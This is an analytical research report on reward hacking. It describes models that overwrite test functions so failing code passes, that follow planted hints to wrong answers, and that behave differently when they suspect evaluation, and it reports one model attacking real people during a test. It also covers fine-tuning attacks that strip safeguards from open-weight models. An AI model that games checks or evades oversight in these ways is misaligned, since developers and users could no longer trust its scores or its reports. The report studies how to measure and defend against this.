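# Fast relearning of corrected reward hacking: a clue to hidden dispositions or a risk in itself

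## Reward hacking, its correction and how relearning speed is measured

Reward hacking is when a language model earns a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended. Developers who find it usually train the model further to stop it. The corrected model may behave well on every test but relearn to cheat after very little additional training. Fast relearning may be a clue that the correction hid a tendency to cheat without removing it. It may also be a risk in itself, because developers and their customers keep training models after the correction.

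### A model that overwrites its tests

The project *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one. Nobody told the model about this loophole. Before training, it exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it was doing so regularly within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it failed the real tests and passed only its own on about 79% of the evaluation problems. Some of the replacement functions returned without checking anything, while others printed the test values but never compared them.

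Suppose the developer notices and trains the model on honest solutions to similar problems, and the rate falls to 1%. A month later, another team trains the model on a new batch of coding tasks, a few of which have the same loophole. After ten steps, it overwrites tests in half of its answers. This part of the example is hypothetical, because *Steering RL Training* compared ways of preventing the habit and did not try to remove it afterwards.

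In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat in a simpler way, corrected it, and then trained it to cheat again. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a hint in the prompt pointed to it. The hint might be a snippet of grading code or a remark that a professor favored option E. The model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint. Training on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers cut this to 5.9%. When the researchers trained the model on cheating examples again, the rate was 7.5% after 500 examples and 35.5% after 2,000.

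Models also relearn behaviors other than reward hacking quickly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models adapt faster to any kind of data they were trained on in an earlier round, and faster still if that round was longer. The pattern held both for harmful answers and for harmless data on the sentiment of film reviews.

### Training, hacking and correction

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two kinds of training discussed in this report. Developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. A model trained this way on examples of cheating learns to cheat.

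In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts rather than copying a given answer. A program or another model scores them, and the training update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Steering RL Training* used a common variant, GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same problem (here 16) and compares each score with the group's average. This training can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it, which is presumably why a behavior that began at 0.09% needed dozens of steps to become established.

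A hackable environment is a reinforcement learning task in which a model can score well by cheating. Such environments are easy to build by accident. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training its own coding model, describes agents that can pass tests by recovering leaked solutions from leftover files or by fetching existing ones over the network. The developers used a dedicated "hack agent" to search their environments for exploits. Repeated rounds of cleaning exposed more exploits until the agent could find no others.

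A model's measured hacking rate depends on what the researchers count as a hack. The 79% in *Steering RL Training* covers only answers that failed the real tests. In another 14% of cases the model solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function, so counting all attempts gives about 93%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies the same trick and also counts only incorrect solutions, but reports 49.8% for an unprotected model under its "Programmer" system prompt, the standing instruction given before the task. Rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, even when the hack is the same.

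Corrective training is further training meant to stop a behavior that a model has already learned. It differs from prevention, such as penalizing hacks while the model is first learning the task. He and colleagues tried several forms, including the supervised fine-tuning described above and reinforcement learning that gave a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. The choice of data also matters. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares three kinds of data for training a model, already damaged by bad medical answers, for 107 more steps: corrected answers to the same questions, good answers to other medical questions, and ordinary chat.

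The residual rate is how often the corrected model still shows the behavior before anyone retrains it. In the hint experiment it was 5.9%. A low rate at one stage of training is weak evidence of a low rate at the next. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how hacking spreads from one task to others, gives an example from a model that had not been corrected. Qwen3-8B hacked at a rate of 0.03 on a separate coding benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, and at 0.17 after reinforcement learning.

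A relearning result also needs a never-trained control, a comparable model that was never trained to cheat but gets the same retraining. If the control picks up the cheating just as fast, the speed mostly reflects how easy the behavior is to learn rather than the corrected model's history. A never-trained model may still cheat, though. In He and colleagues' experiment, the original GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, and the corrected model cheated less often than that.

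*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) shows that comparison with the original model can change how relapse is interpreted. The researchers trained models to ignore misleading cues and then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. On Gemma, Google's open model, the methods lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But cue following also rose in the original model, which had received no corrective training. After subtracting that rise, the researchers could not distinguish any Gemma method's relapse from random variation between runs.

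In a second experiment by He and colleagues, the corrected model surprisingly learned the bad behavior more slowly than the baseline, which was apparently the original model without the earlier bad training. They trained a model on insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, then corrected it and retrained it on 2,000 of the same code examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 7.2% in the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning, and from 1.5% to 13.3% in the baseline.

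### The relearning curve and its two summaries

Suppose we retrain a corrected model by a fixed procedure on fixed data. Let n be the amount of retraining, in examples or update steps, and let r(n) be the rate of reward hacking on a fixed set of test prompts after that amount. The function r(n) is the relearning curve, and its starting point, r(0), is the residual rate.

Researchers seldom report the whole curve. They usually boil it down to one of two numbers:

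- the smallest n at which r(n) reaches some chosen rate q, such as 10%;
- the rate r(N) after some fixed amount of retraining N, such as 1,000 examples.

A small n or a high r(N) means fast relearning. The faster the relearning, the lower the correction's durability, which is how well it survives further training.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measures the amount of training needed to reach a chosen rate. The study edits models to stop them reciting a memorized secret, then counts the training steps until a model gives the secret with a probability above 0.90. One edited version needed one step and the unedited model needed two, so the edit did not make the model more resistant to relearning. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators trained to forget one class of picture, fixes the amount of training at 20 examples and 50 update steps and measures how much of the forgotten class comes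 back. It compares these generators with a control model retrained without those pictures. On handwritten digits, all the treated models recovered less than the control did, but on photographs of faces, one type of generator recovered the forgotten feature more readily than the control.

The two summaries can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Here are invented cheating rates for two corrected models:

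| Retraining examples (n) | 0 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 6% | 12% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Model B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 38% | 70% |

Model A passes 10% by 250 examples, whereas model B is still below it at 500, so A relearns faster by that measure. After 1,000 examples, however, A cheats 19% of the time and B 38%, so B looks worse. Even if relearning speed is always measured by when a model reaches a threshold, the ranking depends on the threshold chosen. B reaches 30% by 1,000 examples, while A doesn't reach it within the table.

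Relearning curves also cross in real experiments. He and colleagues compared supervised correction with PEARL, their own reinforcement learning method, which starts some practice attempts partway through a cheating answer so that the model learns to recover. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL left a lower rate of residual cheating, 1.6% against 3.9% for supervised correction. After retraining on 500 cheating examples, both models cheated about 7.5% of the time, and after 2,000 the model with supervised correction cheated less. On GPT-OSS-20B, the PEARL model cheated less throughout. Testing at a single retraining budget would have missed the crossing, and testing only at 500 examples would have made nearly every correction look resistant to relearning.

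Relearning is also hard to compare between models that start from different levels. Climbs from 2% to 20% and from 15% to 33% are both 18 points, but they may not represent the same amount of relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving many versions of each model during the original unlearning and comparing only those that start from nearly the same level.

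Small rises can also be noise. He and colleagues used 200 test questions and calculated the cheating rate only over those the model answers correctly without the hint, so 5.9% is about seven questions per run. The rise from 5.9% to 7.5% after 500 examples is well within the variation between their training runs, but the jump to 35.5% is outside it.

The amount n is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of the training setup. At a higher learning rate, each example changes the model more. When He and colleagues varied the learning rate twentyfold, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same, but at the highest setting every correction to the hint-following model broke down badly by 2,000 examples. Features of the data unrelated to the behavior can also distort the measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to return to good behavior after only a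 few good examples. The researchers later traced most of that speed to differences in response length. When they evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

Relearning speed depends most on what the retraining data contain, so each measured speed is specific to the data used. Targeted retraining uses data that show or reward the corrected behavior, while unrelated retraining uses data without it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the edited model recovered its secret after one step of training on the secret itself, but showed no sign of it after fifty steps when trained instead on background text from the same field.

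### Why developers cannot simply look inside

Developers would have less need to infer anything from how fast a corrected model relearns to cheat if they could check whether it still had the tendency. Such a tendency is a disposition, meaning a readiness to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever come up. A residual rate near zero is consistent with several internal states. The disposition may be gone, it may be intact but overridden by a newer habit, or the model may have learned to cheat only where it sees no sign of checking. In the last case, an ordinary test will never bring the cheating out.

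Tools for reading a model's internal activity help in some settings. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a simple classifier trained on that activity still detected a secret perfectly in the edited model, even though the model no longer recited it. But the researchers had planted the secret and knew exactly what to look for. *Steering RL Training* used a similar classifier to catch test-overwriting, with about 80% accuracy during one set of runs, but it flagged cheating in progress. A readiness to cheat is harder to detect in a model that is not cheating.

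The model's own account of its behaviour is unreliable. While replacing the tests, Qwen3-4B often wrote code comments suggesting that it was doing nothing deceptive. More capable models do something similar. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the test, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

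Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warned in December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

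Anthropic's own measure counts only cases where a model's awareness of a test is linked to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity showed such a link in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way those choices went, or how far. This puts even r(0) in some doubt for a corrected reward hacker, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test has a low residual rate on the test and possibly a higher one elsewhere.

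### Two readings of fast relearning

On the evidential reading, relearning speed matters only as evidence of whether the correction left a disposition in place. A Bayesian comparison makes this exact by asking how likely the observed speed would be with and without that disposition. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) applies similar reasoning to knowledge. Most unlearning methods lost much of their effect after one pass through similar data, and the researchers concluded that these methods had masked the knowledge rather than erased it.

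If fast relearning is a risk in itself, its speed matters directly, because someone will probably train the model again. The expected harm depends on both that speed and the exposure (the amount of later training that teaches or rewards the behavior). He and colleagues frame the practical question this way, asking whether a suppressed behavior will stay suppressed through later training, whatever the model is like inside.

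## Relearning speed as evidence of a remaining disposition

Suppose a corrected model goes back to overwriting tests after ten steps of new training. On the evidential reading, the developer infers that the mechanism for cheating probably remained in the network after the correction. If the correction only kept that mechanism from affecting the output, a little training should restore the cheating.

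The trouble is that a cheat can also come back quickly because it is easy to learn. A model that had truly lost the habit might pick it up again in the same ten steps. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let D be the case where the disposition survived the correction, R the case where the correction removed it, and F the observation that the behavior returned fast. Then:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | R) × P(R)]

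Take a developer who starts out undecided, so that P(D) and P(R) are both 0.5, and who gives a merely suppressed disposition a 0.9 chance of returning fast. If fast return after true removal has a chance of only 0.1, the probability that the disposition survived rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the hack is easy to learn anyway and that chance is 0.6, the result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6, and the developer has learned little. The same assumptions also fix what a slow return would mean:

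| Chance of fast return after true removal | Probability the disposition survived, after a fast return | Probability the disposition survived, after a slow return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the easy hack in the middle row, a slow return would be more informative than a fast one. How much a fast return shifts P(D) also depends on the prior. Someone who already put P(D) at 0.8, perhaps because so many unlearning methods have turned out to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, would move only to 0.86 after seeing an easy hack return fast.

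All these figures are invented, and the real ones are not known for a corrected model. Estimating them requires models whose internal state is known. Researchers know the history of models they deliberately train to misbehave, but that history isn't enough to determine what a correction left inside them.

### A network with known rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, got around this by training on an artificial grammar whose rules they could trace inside the network. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree. One symbol at the root expands into a pair, each member expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible symbols. At each level a symbol has six possible expansions, which work as synonyms. Level 1 is the bottom of the tree, where the visible pairs form, and level 4 is the root.

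The researchers trained a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the next symbol. After a million steps it had learned the rules at all four levels. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing in the new data penalized the deleted expansions.

They measured the network's output separately from its internal representations. For the output, they parsed sequences the network generated and counted how often each level used a deleted rule. For the representations, they replaced a kept expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal activity before and after. As long as the network represents the two as synonyms, the activity hardly changes.

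The deleted-rule rate fell from about one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. The representations stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more steps before decaying. During that time, the network could still use a deleted rule in the input to predict what should come next, although it almost never produced one.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η. In t steps, a parameter moves a distance proportional to ηt if every update pushes it the same way, but only to η√t if the updates point in random directions. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and to 1/η² under noise. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold, the number of steps needed to suppress the output scaled as 1/η, while the number needed for the representations to decay scaled as 1/η². They also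 altered the training objective so that it stopped pushing on symbols that were already very improbable. The deleted-rule rate then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. So the decay seems to be a by-product of long training rather than a result of continued pressure to suppress the output.

If reward hacking behaves similarly, a developer who stops corrective training soon after the cheating disappears probably stops inside the gap. That is a reason to start with a fairly high P(D) before any relearning test, but only a modest one, since the experiment only narrowed a grammar and involved no reinforcement learning.

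Luo and colleagues tested relearning by taking the network at various points in the restricted training, resetting the optimizer and training it on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until the deleted-rule rate at each level reached 0.45 (the rate in the full grammar is 0.5). For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the full grammar from random initialization.

At levels 2 to 4, the result fits the evidential reading well. While the representations survived, the network relearned the deleted rules faster than a new network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels. This advantage shrank as the restricted training went on. From the latest starting point, after the representations had gone, the network relearned only the root faster than a new network did.

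At the bottom level, by contrast, the fine-tuned network relearned the rules more slowly than a new network learned them from scratch, at every starting point and even where its representations were intact. A new network needs very few steps to learn which visible symbols can form a pair, while the fine-tuned network first had to undo a strong suppression. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning removed the rules.

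Overwriting a test function may well be more like the bottom level than the root. It is a simple trick, and corrective training can make it very unlikely. In that case the 0.9 in the worked example is too high. Suppose that a suppressed disposition returns fast only 30% of the time, because the suppression is deep, and that a model without the disposition learns the hack fast 60% of the time. Contrary to what the developer expected, a fast return would then lower the probability that the disposition survived from 0.5 to 0.33, and a slow return would raise it to 0.64.

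How deeply a behavior is suppressed also affects relearning speed at the other levels. Relearning times began to climb while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could still identify the deleted rules almost perfectly. A developer who doubles the corrective training and sees slower relearning may therefore have suppressed the behavior more deeply without removing any more of it. In the insecure-code experiment by He and colleagues, the corrected model relearned more slowly than the baseline, but this too may reflect suppression rather than removal.

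The grammar's relearning test used only one random seed, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the slow return of the bottom level has a plausible mechanism and appeared at every starting point.

### The secret that came back in one step

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* gives the clearest example of inferring from fast relearning that a disposition remains. One edited model relearned its secret in one step, while the unedited model took two and models edited in other parts of the network took two or three. The paper concludes that a secret relearned so quickly was never removed, and cites a probe that could still detect it.

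The conclusion is probably right, but the speed of relearning adds little support for it. The comparison lacks a never-trained control, which here would be a network with the same training except for the secret. Such a network might also learn one short string within a few steps if it trained on nothing else. Without knowing how fast it learns, we can't estimate P(F | R), and the posterior could lie anywhere from the prior to near certainty.

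The unedited model's count of two steps is also odd, because that model was already above the 0.90 recovery threshold before any retraining and should have needed none. The measurement therefore can't support much of a distinction between one step and three.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's main test of this kind of edit, the probe had to separate one secret from decoys, and the paper warns that such a probe reaches perfect accuracy just by telling strings apart. A better reason to believe the secret survived is that the edit changed less than 1% of the parameters of a four-layer network.

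The same paper has a stronger experiment on a related question, because it includes a model that never memorized the secrets. The researchers trained a "teacher" network on the same prompts with a freshly drawn continuation each time, so that it memorized nothing. They then trained the memorizing network to imitate the teacher's output until it no longer produced its memorized strings. The two networks then behaved alike, but only the imitator carried a trace of memorization. A probe trained on some memorized strings and tested on others scored 0.92 on the imitator's last layer and 0.53, close to guessing, on the teacher's.

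Over the fifty steps of retraining on background text, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a randomly initialized network that had never been trained on it. A model can pass this test whether it still contains the secret or lacks it, so passing is not evidence that the edit removed the secret. Passing does show that the edit withstands some training on text without the secret.

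### How fast a never-trained model learns

The main objection to treating fast relearning as evidence of a remaining disposition is that speed means little without a control model that was never trained to reward hack. A randomly initialized network is a poor substitute because it has to learn everything, so almost any pretrained model will learn almost any task faster.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows that a model can learn a skill much faster than a new model does, even when no one had trained it in that skill and then suppressed it. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on complete games but left replies to check out of the training objective, so the models saw these moves but never had to predict them. When the replies were put back, the most advanced checkpoints reached a fixed level of skill with 0.10% to 0.78%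 of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting fifty warm-up steps that contained none of the restored targets.

The case of a model of molecular formulas is even closer to that of the one-step secret. The model had never trained on closing a ring and gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the researchers restored the ring-closing targets, the probability was 0.36. Someone who saw only those two steps might well have concluded that the model already had a hidden ability to close rings.

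Faster learning of one particular behavior doesn't have to come from a leftover disposition. General ability, which might be expected to speed up all learning, can have the same specific effect. Marosi and Antal compared how quickly chess models learned to answer check correctly with how quickly they learned a scrambled rule that was just as hard to learn from scratch. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule, so their head start was specific to the real one, even though it came entirely from the rest of chess. Ordinary coding practice could likewise prepare a model to overwrite tests, since the trick requires little more than defining a function with a given name.

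The head start also grew as the models improved. In chess and web text, the data needed to acquire a skill fell about tenfold for each fixed increment of progress on the rest of the training data (one unit in the log odds that a fully trained model at the same stage would reach). If hacks behave the same way, P(F | R) rises with capability, and the same fast return is weaker evidence of a remaining disposition in a stronger model. Among models that scored near the floor on a withheld skill, the starting score predicted which of two would learn it with less data only 53% of the time. Two models that never cheat on the tests may therefore relearn at very different speeds for reasons unrelated to past cheating.

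### How much the control repairs

Someone who treats fast relearning as evidence of a remaining disposition can accept that the hack may simply be easy to learn, and ask for a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never cheated. If the corrected model learns the hack faster than that model, ease of learning doesn't explain the difference.

The second experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how the choice of control can change the conclusion. They trained a small model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then on English alone. Within the first hundred steps of English-only training, the model nearly stopped writing French. When they reintroduced French at that point, it recovered almost at once. When they waited until step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. But that English-only model learned French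 faster than a randomly initialized network did. A comparison with the random network alone would therefore have suggested that the later checkpoints retained French from their earlier training.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied a tighter control to single facts. Zhou trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on invented facts. The first was trained on the correct pairing of a name with an answer, the second on the same names, answers and sentence formats but never the pairing, and the third on a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all three on a stream of other new facts until the original ones were partly forgotten, and retrained each on the correct pairings.

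Previously learned facts returned faster in all three training seeds. Over the first 16 updates, their odds rose about a fifth more on average than in the version that had never seen the pairing. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question alone does not explain the result. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts wholly new to the model.

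That effect of history is real but small, and it would be easy to miss in a reward-hacking experiment with a few hundred test questions. The previously learned facts also had a head start when retraining began, which was larger than the measured gain. The advantage remained after Zhou's statistical adjustment for this, though part of the adjustment may rely on extrapolation. The same problem arises with corrected reward hackers, because a higher residual rate of hacking can by itself speed up the return to hacking.

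A never-trained control provides an estimate of P(F | R), but estimating P(F | D) requires a model known to contain something hidden. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built both kinds of model. Two small language models learned the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem made a never-taught version by retraining without 48 of those people, and a suppressed version by unlearning the 48 with the lower layers frozen, so whatever those layers encoded about the cities was still there.

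To test relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured recovery of the other half, whose cities did not appear in the retraining data. A never-taught model cannot work out an invented person's birthplace from other people's, so any recovery must come from something left over from the original training. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the suppressed model than in the never-taught one, and 0.5 means the test cannot tell the two models apart. Ordinary questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Relearning gave 0.65 to 0.80, which is informative, but the never-taught model still scored higher in many individual cases.

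The test is less clean for cheating. Birth cities are arbitrary, so learning some doesn't help a model infer the rest, but a model that learns to overwrite tests on one set of problems can use the same trick on the next set, even if it had never known the trick before. Holding out half of the hackable environments would therefore leave P(F | R) well above zero, and the developer would still need a never-trained model for comparison.

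Kaleem then applied the tests to two standard unlearning methods. NPO trains a model away from the unwanted answers, and RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted material in a random direction. Linear probes scored at or near the same level on the treated models as on the never-taught one, suggesting the facts were gone. But during relearning, the treated models recovered the held-out cities more readily than expected from the control. Kaleem suggests that the parameters may remain close to their earlier values even when the internal activity no longer carries a readable signal. If so, a model can relearn quickly because small parameter changes restore the old behavior, even if the mechanism that produced it is no longer intact. The relearning comparison used only one never-taught model, so it doesn't estimate ordinary variation between training runs.

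None of the unlearned models resembled a model that had never learned the facts. On GPT-2, the smaller of the two models, the never-taught version gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9. The suppressed and NPO-treated versions ranged from −28 to −46, which makes the right answer many millions of times less likely. Some of this drop was general damage, since the cities of people whom no model had been taught about also became less probable, but a sizable part was specific to the forgotten people. Correction may similarly overshoot with a reward hacker, leaving it less likely to hack than a model that never learned to. Its relearning speed would then depend on both how much of the disposition survived and how much overshoot had to be undone, and we could not separate the two from a single speed measurement.

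Relearning speed can also depend on which parameters retraining can change. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines small networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input. Restoring a single parameter to its earlier value partly brought the feature back when the internal representation was fixed, but could have no effect when the representation could adapt. The study does not extend this to language models. Still, a developer who retrains only a small set of added parameters should not assume that full retraining would give the same speed. The control also has to receive exactly the same treatment as the corrected model.

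Even if a gap in relearning speed survives every control, it doesn't show whether the model kept a disposition to cheat or only the knowledge of how to cheat, since either could make relearning fast. Luo and colleagues separated the two in their grammar experiment. They gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules and let it write the rest. For a long stretch of training, the network's continuations still fit the deleted rules in the first half, but the continuations themselves used the permitted rules almost every time. A coding model that can recognize an overwritten test in someone else's work has kept the same kind of knowledge, and that alone might let it quickly relearn to overwrite tests.

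## Relearning speed as a direct measure of risk

A developer may run every available control and still not know whether a corrected model kept its disposition to cheat. The developer must decide whether to release the model anyway, and the relearning curve bears directly on that decision. The argument for using it has three premises:

1. Someone will train the model further.
2. Some of that training will teach or reward the cheating.
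3. The harm depends on what the model does after that training, whatever is going on inside it.

If all three hold, a model that relearns quickly is riskier than an otherwise similar model that relearns slowly, even if the correction removed every trace of the old habit.

The first premise is hard to dispute. He and colleagues note that fine-tuning often continues after a model's release, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The second will be true of some copies and false of many others, so the argument needs an estimate of how often it holds. One objection to the third is that a hidden disposition could also lead a model to cheat in situations no test covered. That is a reason to care about the model's internals, but only because they would help predict unmeasured behavior.

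Measuring this risk doesn't require a control model that was never trained to hack. Even if any model would learn a hack in ten steps, the next team to train this one in a hackable environment will still end up with a cheating model. A control does help in deciding whether to start again from a model that never cheated.

### The expected rate of cheating

Let a training route be one kind of later training, such as fine-tuning on a company's customer-service chats or reinforcement learning on a new batch of coding tasks. The expected rate of cheating across all copies of the model is:

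R = Σ_k q_k E[r_k(n)]

Here q_k is the share of copies that take route k, and the shares add to 1. If some copies do far more work than others, it makes sense to weight each copy by the number of tasks it handles. The relearning curve for route k is r_k(n), where n is the copy's exposure. In reinforcement learning, n should count the hackable tasks rather than the rewarded hacks, because the number of rewarded hacks depends on how often the model tries to cheat. Unrelated training can also bring cheating back, so it has its own routes, with n counting all the training examples.

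If nobody retrains a copy (n = 0), it cheats at the residual rate. Even this rate can change, because people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal representations without changing its weights, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out.

The E stands for an expected value, which we need because exposure varies between copies and two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. Plugging in the average exposure would give the wrong answer. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks with no retraining, 9% after 500 examples and 38% after 1,000. If half the copies get no retraining and the other half get 1,000 examples, the average exposure is 500, but the average rate is 19.5% rather than the 9% for a model retrained on 500 examples.

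Expected harm is R multiplied by the number of tasks and by the average harm per act of cheating. If that average differs between routes, each route's term in the sum should be multiplied by its own average.

Detection complicates this. Suppose a copy would do M tasks, cheats on each with probability r, and has a chance d of being caught each time it cheats, after which its owner withdraws it. The expected number of cheats is then:

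(1 − (1 − rd)^M) / d

If M = 1,000 and the owner catches 1% of cheats, a copy that cheats 2% of the time does so about 18 times before it is withdrawn or finishes its work, and a copy that cheats 30% of the time does so about 95 times. If the owner catches 10%, the figures are about 9 and 10. When detection is good, a fifteenfold difference in cheating rates hardly changes the number of cheats, because the worse copy is withdrawn sooner.

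Relearning speed therefore matters most for hacks that are hard to notice. Overwriting a test function, for example, makes broken code appear to work. A customer who retrains a model may also have little reason to look for cheating if they rely on the developer's tests of the original.

### Two models and a break-even point

In another hypothetical example, Model A cheats on 2% of tasks now and would cheat on 30% after a given retraining. Model B cheats on 5% now and would cheat on 10% after the same retraining. Model A would do better on an ordinary test before release.

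Now suppose that 10% of copies go through this retraining and nobody touches the rest:

- For A, R = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.
- For B, R = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%.

A is still the safer model. If the share is 20%, the order changes:

- For A, R = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%.
- For B, R = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.0%.

If q is the share of copies retrained this way, R in percentage points is 2 + 28q for A and 5 + 5q for B. The two are equal when 23q = 3, so B is safer once q exceeds 3/23, or about 13%. If each cheat in a retrained copy does twice as much harm, perhaps because it takes longer to discover, the break-even share falls to 3/43, or about 7%.

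### Tests of downloadable models

Researchers who study safeguards on open-weight models already treat relearning speed as a direct measure of risk. A developer can't recall such a model or control what people train it to do, so its behavior on release day is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. Most of this work concerns dangerous knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to reward hacking.

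Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, define a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after an adversary with limited computing power has retrained it. They exclude adversaries with a large share of the computing power used for the original training, since those could build a model without safeguards anyway.

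The training method TAR simulates short retraining attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that the attacks fail. One test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored 70.5%. The unlearning method RMU reduced this to 31.2%, and TAR reduced it to 28.1%, so the two models looked almost equally safe before retraining. After retraining, the RMU model scored 64.9% and the TAR model 35.2%, averaged over 26 attacks.

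The result proved fragile when *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) repeated three of the attacks on a later TAR model with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. In the reruns, the best result for every attack was above 60%, close to the original model's score. The earlier figures were within the range of the new ones, so the first test was not faulty, but one run gave a poor estimate of what retraining could do. Estimating E[r_k(n)] for a corrected reward hacker likewise takes several runs.

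These tests can also help show whether fast relearning is a clue to hidden dispositions. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) gives two reasons to run them. The first is to measure the risk directly for models that people can download, steal or fine-tune through a developer's service. The second is to learn about weaknesses to prompts that nobody has thought of yet, which matters even if nobody ever retrains the model.

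Che and colleagues took models treated with eight unlearning methods and retrained them with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For every method that left the model usable, retraining could restore more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the dangerous-biology questions. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks also recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. Retraining therefore gave a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might recover.

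OpenAI used a test of this kind when deciding whether to release GPT-OSS. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described training the larger version, before its release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They argued that a key flaw of refusal tests was that they covered only the version a developer released. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

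Retraining cut refusals to nearly zero and raised scores on many biology tests, but barely helped with cybersecurity. On almost all of OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. It was also only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology, which contributed to the decision to release the original model. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do.

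They also warned against looking only at how much risk each release adds, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if none added much. A developer who asks only whether a corrected model relearns to cheat faster than its predecessor could make the same mistake.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) aimed to make such tests comparable. It put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, searched over the settings for each, and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack.

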